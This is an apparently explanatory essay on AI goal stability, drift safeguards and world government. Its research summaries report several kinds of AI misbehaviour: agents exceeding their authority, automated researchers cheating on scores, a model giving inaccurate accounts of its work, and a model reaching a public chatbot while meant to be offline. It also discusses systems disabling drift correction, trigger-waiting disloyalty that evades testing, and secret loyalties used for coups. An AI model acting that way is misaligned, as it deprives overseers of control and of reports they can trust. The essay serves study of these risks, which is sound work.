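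One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which can be defined the same way whatever model of physics the agent uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders want the agent to change the world, and an agent whose only goal is a signal may manipulate the signal.

He proposes translating the goal from the old model into the new one. For each state in the new model, his method finds a probability distribution over states in the old one, so that each model predicts the other's behaviour as closely as possible. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. In his test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. In the best of ten runs, the method matched each end of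 the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

This case is easy because the agent can see when it has reached an end. Suppose it had instead wanted to stand at the third of the four positions. De Blanc's figures would then give full value to the fourth of the five positions in the new corridor and about half value to the third. That is correct if the goal meant "next to the right-hand end", but wrong if it meant "two steps from the left-hand end". Both descriptions matched the same position in the old corridor, so the original goal doesn't settle which one to use. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large model. Concepts such as a person or a free choice would presumably be much harder to translate than a position in a corridor.

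### Errors at each handover

The risk of error accumulates each time one AI system replaces another. If each replacement has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a lasting error, the original goals have a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) of surviving 1,000 replacements and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. An institution that replaced its systems every ten years for a million years would make 100,000 replacements. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping its goals, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 950,000 per replacement.

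Small errors can also add up over many successions. If each succession shifts the goals slightly in a random direction, the shifts partly cancel out, and 1,000 successions typically move the goals about 32 times as far as one does. If every shift goes the same way, for instance towards whatever makes a system easier to run, 1,000 successions move them 1,000 times as far.

### Trusting a successor by proof

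An agent that could prove that its successors are safe would not have to accept any such error rate. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The tiling problem is how the original agent can trust that every later version will share its goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 draft, for agents that take an action only if they can prove from their axioms that it is safe. Suppose such an agent is to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it cannot predict what they will be, and a successor it could fully predict would add little. It therefore has to prove that any action the successor proves safe is safe.

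If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent has to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion about safety. Löb's theorem makes this impossible for any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic. The theorem is that if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. The proof uses □P to mean "P is provable" and starts with a sentence L that is equivalent to "if □L, then P". Such a sentence always exists.

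1. The axioms prove that L implies "if □L, then P". So if L is provable, "if □L, then P" is provable too.
2. If L is provable, it is also provable that L is provable. Combining this with step 1, □L implies □P.
3. By assumption, □P implies P. So □L implies P.
4. Step 3 is just the sentence L, so the axioms have now proved L. It follows that □L is true and provable, and by step 3 the axioms prove P.

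P can be any statement, including "this reactor is safe" or "1 = 2". An agent that could prove in general that its own reasoning is trustworthy could therefore prove that every action is safe.

The agent can still trust a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose the lowest level is the axioms of arithmetic, and each higher level adds the statement that the axioms of the level below prove only truths. An agent at level 10,000 can trust a successor at level 9,999. With one succession per century, it would take a million years to reach the lowest level, so for a finite period the obstacle is less serious than it looks. But an agent that rewrote itself every second would reach it in under three hours.

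According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also contains two ways around the decline. Each constructs an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's power of proof falls below a chosen level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reason about themselves, and presents two logics that avoid the problem.

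*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a more basic objection to relying on proof. An agent can prove theorems of pure mathematics without observing anything, but a proof about its surroundings has to start from assumed probabilities, so the conclusion is no more reliable than a statistical estimate.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its response to every possible observation in a single calculation. It then has no reason to modify itself, provided its success depends only on how it behaves, not how it thinks. But no realistic agent could work out all its responses at once.

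The main theorem of Demski and colleagues covers an agent that makes one choice at a time. The agent knows the rule by which it will make later choices but not what those choices will be, and it still never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem requires strong assumptions, including that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also value its best future action at least as highly as if it already knew what that action was. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows for errors in that estimate. These errors add directly to how attractive a self-modification can look, so they must shrink to zero as the agent learns.

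A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this research, suggests avoiding some of the difficulty by keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed while the AI system below it becomes very powerful. This would protect the way the system learns, but not necessarily the goals it ends up with. Tiling theorems have a similar limit, because they cover only the changes an agent makes on purpose, and an agent with no wish to rewrite itself could still drift as it learns.

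### Safeguards against drift

Forethought describes an institution that could tolerate some drift in its AI systems' goals, mainly by giving more control to systems that have changed little since their last thorough test.

For the hardest decisions, the institution would restart original copies as judges and compare their verdicts. It would have to brief new judges for each case, telling them only what they needed to know, so that they had little chance to drift. Besides verdicts that depend on the order of the arguments, Forethought suggests two signs that a better-informed copy has drifted. It might contradict a clearly stated original principle, or an uninformed copy might hear an accurate summary of its reasoning and be confident that it had broken a rule. This safeguard would miss any flaw that the original already had, and it could give a false alarm if the uninformed copy hadn't learnt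 enough to understand the conclusion.

Systems that do routine work could go back to a tested state at regular intervals. If a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of drifting in each month of continuous work, the chance that it drifts within a century is 70 per cent without resets. With monthly resets, the institution should still expect about one episode of drift per century, but each would last less than a month unless the system used that time to disable the next reset. Resets also erase experience, which rules out frequent resets for any job that takes years to understand. A reset would not remove drift that the system had already passed on, for instance in notes that its next version reads.

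A vote among copies with slightly different histories would protect against random drift, but it would require running every copy. If five copies each independently err 1 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions, by the same arithmetic as for stored digits. At one decision a day, that is about once every 280 years. But if one decision in a thousand involves an argument that misleads all the copies, the institution will make a wrong decision about every three years, however many copies vote.

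Supervisors could avoid such an argument by not hearing all of it. In Forethought's example, an AI researcher spends a long time on a difficult subject, and copies that have spent much less time on it approve each insight or design. The copies might not be able to judge every step, but they could block anything plainly catastrophic. They could check only that the researcher intends to follow a central interpreter's rulings, which is simpler than comparing its values with a long and complex original. But this makes the interpreter a single point of failure unless there are several. Supervision also slows the work, may block good ideas that the supervisors don't understand, and would miss a harmful plan made of steps that each look harmless.

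Before trusting a system, the institution could test it in thousands of simulated situations, especially emergencies in which disloyalty would do the most damage. If the testers are at least as capable as the system, they should notice any flaw that would reveal to the system that it is in a simulation. If the system is slightly more capable than the testers, the institution could use many testers and give them more computing time. If the tests caught 99 out of every 100 errors, the chance of keeping the original goals through 1,000 successions would rise from 37 to 99 per cent.

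But some situations are too long to simulate, such as a career that lasts for decades. Others are impossible to produce on demand. For example, a disloyal system could wait to act until somebody showed it the prime factors of a particular enormous number. The testers couldn't calculate the factors, but the system could check them by multiplying them. Testers might also drift if they see the same information as the system they are testing, in which case the institution would have to reset both.

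The institution might detect a system that is waiting to betray it by reading the system's internal states. It could look for signs that the system was trying to work out whether it was being tested, or alter the system's beliefs so that it was sure it wasn't. A monitor could also detect a sudden change in a system's goals without reading the argument that caused it. By 2020, researchers at OpenAI had put a lot of work into one neural network and understood a small part of it in great detail. Forethought hopes that many copies of an AGI could do the same for every part of a large network. It thinks an institution that funds this analysis, and chooses its systems partly because they are easy to interpret, could more likely than not achieve a high degree of transparency eventually. Until then, the tools would miss any goal in a part of the network that they couldn't interpret.

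Resets and some of these tests would be seriously unethical if done to human minds, and Forethought accepts that AI systems might matter morally too.

The judges, voters, supervisors and testers might all be copies of one design, so an argument that exploits a weakness in that design could get past all four at once. If the four checks instead each missed 10 per cent of cases of drift independently, only 1 case in 10,000 would get past them all.

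As a last resort, the institution could refuse to consider such arguments. It could build weak AI systems to recognise them, keep the arguments away from everyone else, and choose a safe but inferior option whenever a decision seemed to depend on one. It could go further and halt philosophy, or even all technological progress. Its values might then survive even if they were incoherent, because nobody would discover the problem. But these measures would prevent the institution from correcting real moral mistakes and leave it unprotected against any danger it had refused to study. Halting technological progress too early could leave it stuck on Earth.

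Forethought adds that if moral reflection led every institution that pursued it to similar conclusions, only institutions that refused some of that reflection could preserve different values. The range of values an institution could keep fixed would then depend on how much reflection it was willing to give up.

### Whether mathematics rules out permanent alignment

Some critics think no safeguards can work indefinitely, even all of these together. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI is uncontrollable, partly because people cannot fully predict, explain or verify the behaviour of a system more intelligent than they are.

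Eubanks bases his version on the halting problem, which rules out a general test of whether self-modifying systems will eventually destroy themselves. To be sure of keeping its rule against self-destruction, such a system would have to simulate every situation it might meet and every chain of rule changes that might follow. Rice's theorem extends this limit to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, including whether a program will always pursue a certain goal.

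Eubanks then proposes multiplying the chance that any such system survives by 1 − Ω, where Ω is roughly the probability that a program made of random digits will eventually halt, a number nobody can calculate. This step doesn't follow, because a carefully designed system is not a random program, so Ω is not its chance of destroying itself.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an automated gate that must accept or reject every proposed update to an AI system. It proves that no gate can always reach a decision, accept every improvement and reject every other update. For any gate that always reaches a decision, somebody could write an update that runs a copy of the gate on the update's own code, then works badly if the copy accepts it and well if the copy rejects it, so either verdict is wrong.

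Letting the gate make random decisions does not remove the problem, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the gate's code secret might stop a particular attacker from writing the update, but the gate would still be wrong about it. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a human, because a human is not a program in the model. Forethought's judges, including any emulated humans, would be programs, so this exception would not cover a gate that relied on them.

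However, an institution that wants to keep its goals only needs a gate that never accepts a bad update, even if it also rejects good ones. A gate that rejects everything meets that standard. A more useful gate would accept only updates that come with a proof of improvement. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must reject infinitely many real improvements. This could be a serious handicap against competitors, but a dominant institution might tolerate it.

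Eubanks accepts that a result about all programs need not apply to one designed to be easy to check. He mentions Byron Cook's project, which aimed to build tools that could prove that programs halt "99.9 percent of the time on programs written by humans". The theorems rule out a universal checker, but an institution could still use only systems with suitable proofs and require that any successors they produce have such proofs too.

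Moser and colleagues give a simple example of a restriction that works. The gate considers a limited number of updates and judges each only by what it does within a fixed time, so it can run them all and find an improvement if there is one. The self-defeating update fails against this gate because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time limit.

But the gate then guarantees only what it can measure. Suppose a system can do 20 tasks correctly, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes the system fast enough at one task but unable to do another. After ten updates, its score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks it can do has fallen from 20 to 10. Every update passed the gate, though nobody was trying to cheat. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. For an institution meant to last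 a million years, the equivalent would be a change that does harm only after centuries, and no practical test could run that long.

A proof could in principle cover periods too long to test, but it would only show that a program meets a formal description. Nobody has such a description of human values, or even of a goal such as preserving democracy. This seems a bigger obstacle to permanent alignment than the halting problem, because engineers can choose to build only programs whose behaviour they can prove, but they would still need a formal description of the goal.

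### How confident Forethought is

All of this assumes that somebody can build an aligned AGI. Forethought thinks that a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version of the problem. Its systems would not have to exceed human ability or compete with unaligned systems, which the institution could ban, so it could use slow and expensive methods. Their values would also only have to be close to those of their makers. Someone who expected a long series of human successors to distort their wishes might prefer an AI system that matched those wishes imperfectly but then stayed the same.

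Forethought still regards alignment and the prevention of drift as less certain than the rest of its case. It knows of no credible objection to total stability, but it has no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. Overall, it thinks an institution could, more likely than not, effectively eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. That estimate is for an institution free to use every safeguard on the list, including a halt to philosophy.

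## What experiments on present AI systems show about lasting goals

Forethought's estimate is about AI systems that nobody has built yet. The most capable systems today are language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text and often run as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. A language model acquires some goals in training, which adjusts the numbers inside its neural network (the weights), and others from written instructions for a particular job. Experiments on "goal drift" mostly test whether a model keeps following its written instructions, because these are easy to set and check. A model can abandon an instruction without any change in the values it acquired in training, so goal drift in this sense is not always value drift.

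### Whether agents keep an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had a written goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It also received emails and news articles favouring a competing goal, such as maximising profit, but none contained an instruction to change its goal. The drift score, from 0 to 1, measured how far this pressure reduced the share of the budget that the model invested in line with its goal. Models told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and models told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling a model that its goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

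In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while, as a means of cutting emissions later, and then switch back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought across 240 runs, some with 64 rounds before the switch. In the hardest versions, though, it kept some stocks it should have sold.

Most models drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message of meaningless repetition, so the length of the text did not seem to be the main cause of the drift. But when they replaced the models' earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, although most correlations were not statistically significant.

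Those models are now old, and newer ones pass the basic test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated it with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several others, using a more explicit instruction, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. However, they ran each model only ten times. If a model never drifted in ten runs, its failure rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence.

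They also changed the written goal from profit to emissions partway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. An institution would also have to guard against this kind of stability, in which it keeps pursuing a goal after its owners have replaced it.

Training affects which instructions last. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 tasks with a rule to follow, such as favouring speed over repeated security checks, while comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini showed no sign of deliberately breaking the speed rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. The tasks came in random order, so harder tasks at the end cannot explain the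 rise. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model largely kept to the rule.

GPT-5 mini seems to have fallen back on values from its training when its instructions conflicted with them. If so, an institution should try to train its most important goals into its AI systems instead of relying on written instructions. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either rule in this test, and in another test comments in the code led Grok to drop a rule protecting people's privacy.

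### Whether agents stay within their authority

An agent can also keep its goal but exceed its authority in pursuing it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks in areas such as office work, finance and security. Each task had a permitted method and a tempting shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox for material to improve an email. The table shows results for five of the models.

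| Model | Tasks completed | Runs that broke a limit | Tasks completed within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

All the models that completed at least 90 per cent of the tasks broke a limit in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Llama 4 Maverick rarely broke one, but it did little of the work. Adding a separate planning stage cut the share of runs in which Qwen3.6-35B broke a limit from 61 to 8 per cent. But even in the runs where it stayed within its limits, the model then completed only 23 per cent of tasks, down from 94 per cent.

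Cao and colleagues stress that these are not failure rates for ordinary use. Their automated filter accepted a task only if two test models took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. One of those models was Qwen3.6-35B, which has the highest rate in the table. A human checker judged the permitted route workable in only 14 of 20 sampled tasks, although for 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one model finished without breaking a limit.

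For lasting goals, whether a model fails consistently on the same tasks matters more than its overall failure rate. If one of the three worst models broke a limit on a task at least once, it did so in about 83 to 86 per cent of its attempts at that task, on average. A vote among copies of such a model would usually approve the violation, unless the copies judged actions more carefully than they chose them.

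### Whether further learning changes values

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious advice in conversations about other subjects, and sometimes argued that AI should rule over humans.

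Betley's team chose harmful examples on purpose. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for similar changes in agents that were only trying to improve at their work. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. As two models trained this way for 200 steps, the share of harmful requests they handled safely tended to fall. One of them started as a base model, which has not yet been trained to be a safe assistant, so it had few settled values to lose. But a larger model that had already received such training also became less safe after practising on planning tasks it had generated itself.

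Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and wrote itself notes on useful strategies. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but 54.4 per cent once it had the notes. The share of these requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Deleting the notes should restore the original behaviour, but the agent would also lose what it had learnt about programming.

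Experience can also teach an agent the wrong measure of success. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent could consult records of earlier jobs and the feedback on them. In more than 60 per cent of these cases, leading models chose whatever had earned good feedback before, even though it harmed the user or the business. For example, a customer service agent might offer refunds to customers who had not asked for them.

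Even rare changes in values could accumulate over many conversations and alter a whole society of AI systems if they mostly went the same way. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated conversations between characters with assigned values. By its stricter measure, values drifted in 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o's characters and 6.4 per cent of those of a small model, Gemma-4-E4B. But all the models tended to push their characters towards putting survival and security first.

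Amaral and Aschheim (2025), in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, expect AI systems to become harder to change as they approach AGI. They use "lock-in" to mean that a model's traits come to resist outside steering, which is much narrower than the settling of a civilisation's future. They trained four small models to act like a cautious scientist and measured how consistently each refused requests when the prompts varied. In one model this measure rose from 47 to 64 per cent within 20 training steps, but drifted back towards its starting level by step 75. In another it rose from 17 to more than 80 per cent, partly because the model was adding more disclaimers. These results show that training can change behaviour quickly, but not that the change will last. Amaral and Aschheim also predict that hardened traits will survive further training and pass to other models, but they have not tested this.

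### Whether traits pass from one model to the next

Some traits can pass from one AI model to another through seemingly unrelated training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model that favoured owls generate lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those lists. The second model came to favour owls too, though the numbers contained no reference to owls. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. The effect generally did not occur when the two models had different starting weights. An institution therefore could not rely on inspecting training data to stop its AI systems from passing flaws to successors built on the same base model.

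A model can also drift from its goal after reading the work of a predecessor that drifted. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over the simulated fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted over 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when they ran the fund from the start, tended to drift further from it when they took over. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

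Nearly all the models recovered when the researchers repeated this test in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put patients in order. The researchers suggest that this job was simpler and involved fewer choices. Good behaviour may also carry over from one model to another. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work than when it continued its own, although most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

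Inherited drift could therefore undo a reset if the restored system reads the old one's files.

### Whether developers can find and repair faults

AI systems can already help to repair faults that developers know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to devise training methods against ten faults in small models, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes). Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. For every fault, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test that the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked against only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

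The same study tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one, which an institution might have to do whenever it upgraded its AI systems. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

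A monitor confirmed that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the study reports came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks. This is a serious gap, because self-training on ordinary tasks was enough to weaken safe behaviour in Shao's experiments.

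This approach can repair a fault only if there is a way to measure it first. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that important parts of alignment research are hard to check, so automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers might then wrongly believe that a new system was aligned, even if no AI system had tried to mislead them.

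In September 2026 OpenAI found that its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model also gave less accurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI shelved the October release and plans to investigate the cause.

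Alignment can evidently get worse from one version to the next, even at a company that tests for it. Tests detected the problem here, and OpenAI gave up a planned release as a result. But we can't infer from one success how many faults such tests miss.

Stopping a problem can also take hours after it is detected. During a training run on 20 September, a different OpenAI model reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

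### From thousands of runs to a million years

Cao and colleagues analysed 25,207 runs, too few to show that an AI system is reliable enough to keep its goals for a million years without correction. Even if none had broken a limit, they could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 8,400 runs would do so.

A system that drifts once in a million tasks and does a billion tasks a year will drift a thousand times a year. To have a 90 per cent chance of never drifting in a million years, it would have to drift no more than about once in 9.5 quadrillion tasks. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about 28 million years of its work without any drift.

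Lasting stability would therefore have to come from correction. If each of an institution's AI systems had a 1 per cent chance of drifting each year, and the institution found and repaired a drifted system after a month on average, only about 1 in 1,200 systems would be drifted and unrepaired at any given time. That share would not grow, however long the institution lasted.

This calculation assumes that drift doesn't spread. If drifted systems can affect others through their records or the training data they produce, drift behaves like an infection. It dies out if each drifted system affects fewer than one other, on average, before the institution repairs it. If each would affect two others in an otherwise healthy population, drift spreads until about half the systems have it at any time. The experiments on inheritance show that drift can pass between models, but they don't measure how fast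 it would spread through an institution.

Even an institution that controlled the spread could fail if a drifted system disabled the process that corrects drift. If there were a thousand cases of drift a year, a 90 per cent chance of avoiding this for a million years would require that fewer than one case in 9.5 billion disable the process. None of these experiments measures how often drifted systems would do so.

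## Whether one world order could form and endure

An institution whose AI systems stayed loyal could still lose to an outside enemy. Forethought's 2023 report therefore assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance when it argues that one could last for millions of years. Such a world order would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

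### How a singleton could form

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form, partly because people have come to live in larger and larger political units. They went from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also have regional alliances and global institutions. But many of those units grew by uniting against a rival, and a world government would have none. The number of sovereign states has also risen since the Second World War. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today.

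He also expects demand for a singleton to grow if problems that only a singleton can solve, such as arms races, get worse. A catastrophe could speed this up, since the League of Nations and the United Nations were each founded after a world war. But neither took control of its members' armies. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to establish, while cryptography could make central control harder.

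Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a faster route, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government without anybody planning it. The project's board would choose the goals of its AI systems and so control whatever those systems built. If the systems improved quickly enough, the project could soon automate almost the whole economy, raise its own army, disarm other states and stop rivals from catching up. Nobody could then force the project to give power back, though it might choose to.

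This would require AI progress that is very fast, continues for a long time and depends little on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. Other countries could threaten a government project with war, or withhold parts for making chips, until it shared its AI. They would have less leverage over a coalition of governments that controlled the whole supply chain. A small group might also seize power from inside. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post about lock-in, describes how somebody could train a secret loyalty into a widely used AI system and later use that system to stage a coup.

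A coalition would have to agree on how to share votes. Forethought suggests fixed shares, because if votes depended on population, a country could outvote the rest by creating digital citizens or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. But fixed shares would gradually stop matching the countries' populations. Forethought would make the first agreement temporary, with a set date for renegotiation, like the agreement that first governed the satellite consortium Intelsat. It expects people to design a better world government after more thought and with the help of AGI. It also recommends giving excluded countries large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, since they might otherwise steal the AI or attack the project before it was finished.

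States could instead keep their own governments and let AI enforce a treaty between them. Rival states often fail to reach a deal that would benefit both because neither can trust the other to keep it after the balance of power shifts. Forethought's 2023 report proposes that rivals jointly design AI systems whose goal is the agreed compromise, and give them enough military power to enforce it. If these systems could overrule both states on major questions, the systems would be the singleton.

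According to MacAskill, each side would have to verify that all of the other side's military and police AI systems were aligned with the treaty. Inspectors would need to read a system's goals from its neural network, which nobody can yet do reliably. They would also need to know that no undeclared systems existed. The Soviet Union hid a very large biological weapons programme from its treaty partners, and software is easier to hide than a weapons factory.

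Governments are still far from anything like this. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and six technology companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *"Robust Internal Control"*. Neither agreement gives anyone the power to stop a government or company from building a dangerous AI system.

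### Theories that predict a world government

Some scholars expect the world to unite even without AGI. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that several prominent theories of international relations support this expectation. Their paper, for Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, defines a world system of governance as a set of global institutions that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. Such a system could be a world state with a monopoly on force or a voluntary union of sovereign countries.

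Realists think states put their own security first because no higher authority protects them. Some realists concluded after 1945 that nuclear weapons would force states to unite, since even a small state could now destroy a large one. James Burnham predicted in 1947 that either civilisation would be destroyed or a world empire would gain sole control of nuclear weapons. Almost eighty years later, neither has happened. Daniel Deudney, also a realist, rejects a world state and proposes a system in which several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use weapons of mass destruction.

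Liberal theorists expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war becomes almost impossible, as it has within the European Union. Institutions take less effort to maintain than to set up, so states have a reason to stay in them. Jebari and Adler note that world trade rose from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. If the trend continues and liberal theory is right, they expect a world system to form within a few centuries. But heavy trade among the European powers before 1914 did not prevent the First World War.

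The realist John Mearsheimer rejects the liberal prediction. He argues that institutions are mostly tools of powerful states, so no state that wants to keep its sovereignty will submit to one peacefully. He also thinks no state could conquer the world, because projecting military power across oceans is so hard. Jebari and Adler reply that satellites, long-range drones, nuclear-powered fleets and cyber warfare have made oceans a weaker barrier. They answer his objection about institutions only by saying that liberal scholars dispute it, though it is the more damaging objection to a world government formed by consent. If Mearsheimer is right about institutions but wrong about oceans, one state or coalition would have to impose the new order.

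In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt guesses that a world state will form within about 200 years. Wendt is a constructivist, meaning that he explains what states do by shared ideas such as honour. According to Jebari and Adler, he starts from the desire of people and nations to be recognised as equals, which is sometimes stronger than their desire for safety. On this view, an unequal relationship is unstable because the weaker side will resist and the stronger side gains little from the respect of people it looks down on.

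Wendt argues that when states recognise one another, they fight more limited wars and eventually coexist in peace. They then have a reason to defend one another against the few remaining aggressors, but any state could still withdraw from this arrangement. He concludes that only a world state with a legitimate monopoly on force could turn recognition into a right. He accepts that there may be setbacks on the way, but thinks they would not last because every other system will eventually break down.

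The last step is the weakest. France and Germany now recognise each other fairly securely without a common army, and a system like Deudney's might let all states do the same. People could also see a world state coming and decide against it. Bostrom allows for such resistance if the drawbacks and risks of forming a singleton outweigh the benefits. Civilisation also has to survive in the meantime. At Ord's estimate of a 1-in-6 risk per century, it would have a 69 per cent chance of surviving for 200 years.

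The theories agree less than they seem to, because one predicts a world state, another a system of shared controls and another a union of sovereign countries. Jebari and Adler's definition is broad enough to include all of these, which makes their conclusion more likely to be true but less informative. Wendt's argument that a world state would last applies only to one that treats everyone as an equal, so it would not apply to an order imposed by whoever built AGI first. Jebari and Adler claim that a world system would probably make the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, survivable, but not that it would protect civilisation for a billion years.

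### How an AGI-enforced constitution would work

The case for a singleton that lasts millions of years depends on AI instead of consent. MacAskill imagines a dominant country, coalition or world government that wants to make a constitution permanent. It would take four steps:

1. It aligns an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It lets this AGI run the country, or builds every military and police AI system to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear. These systems also stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
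3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that the enforcers have kept their goals as they learned.

MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

In Forethought's 2023 report, loyal AI systems would do every job the institution needs to survive, so a strike or mutiny by humans would not threaten it. Opponents could threaten it only by doing active harm. The institution would be larger than any existing state, but Forethought sees no fundamental barrier to that size, since China already governs almost a fifth of the world's people.

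The institution's opponents could do serious harm mainly by building weapons of mass destruction, building an organisation of similar strength, or leaving for space and founding a rival civilisation. The institution would have to watch for all three, though it could stop guarding against departures once it controlled all the resources within reach. Any civilisation that wants to survive may need to control weapons of mass destruction anyway, so Forethought does not count that as an extra burden of permanent rule.

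The institution might also have to ban AI systems more capable than its own, because its watchers might not understand what those systems were doing. But it could allow elections, and it would have little reason to censor opinions unless certain arguments could corrupt its AI systems.

Most natural disasters would not threaten it either. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger people worldwide mainly by filling the sky with dust, which stops plants from growing for several years. AI systems could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled, though any humans would still need food.

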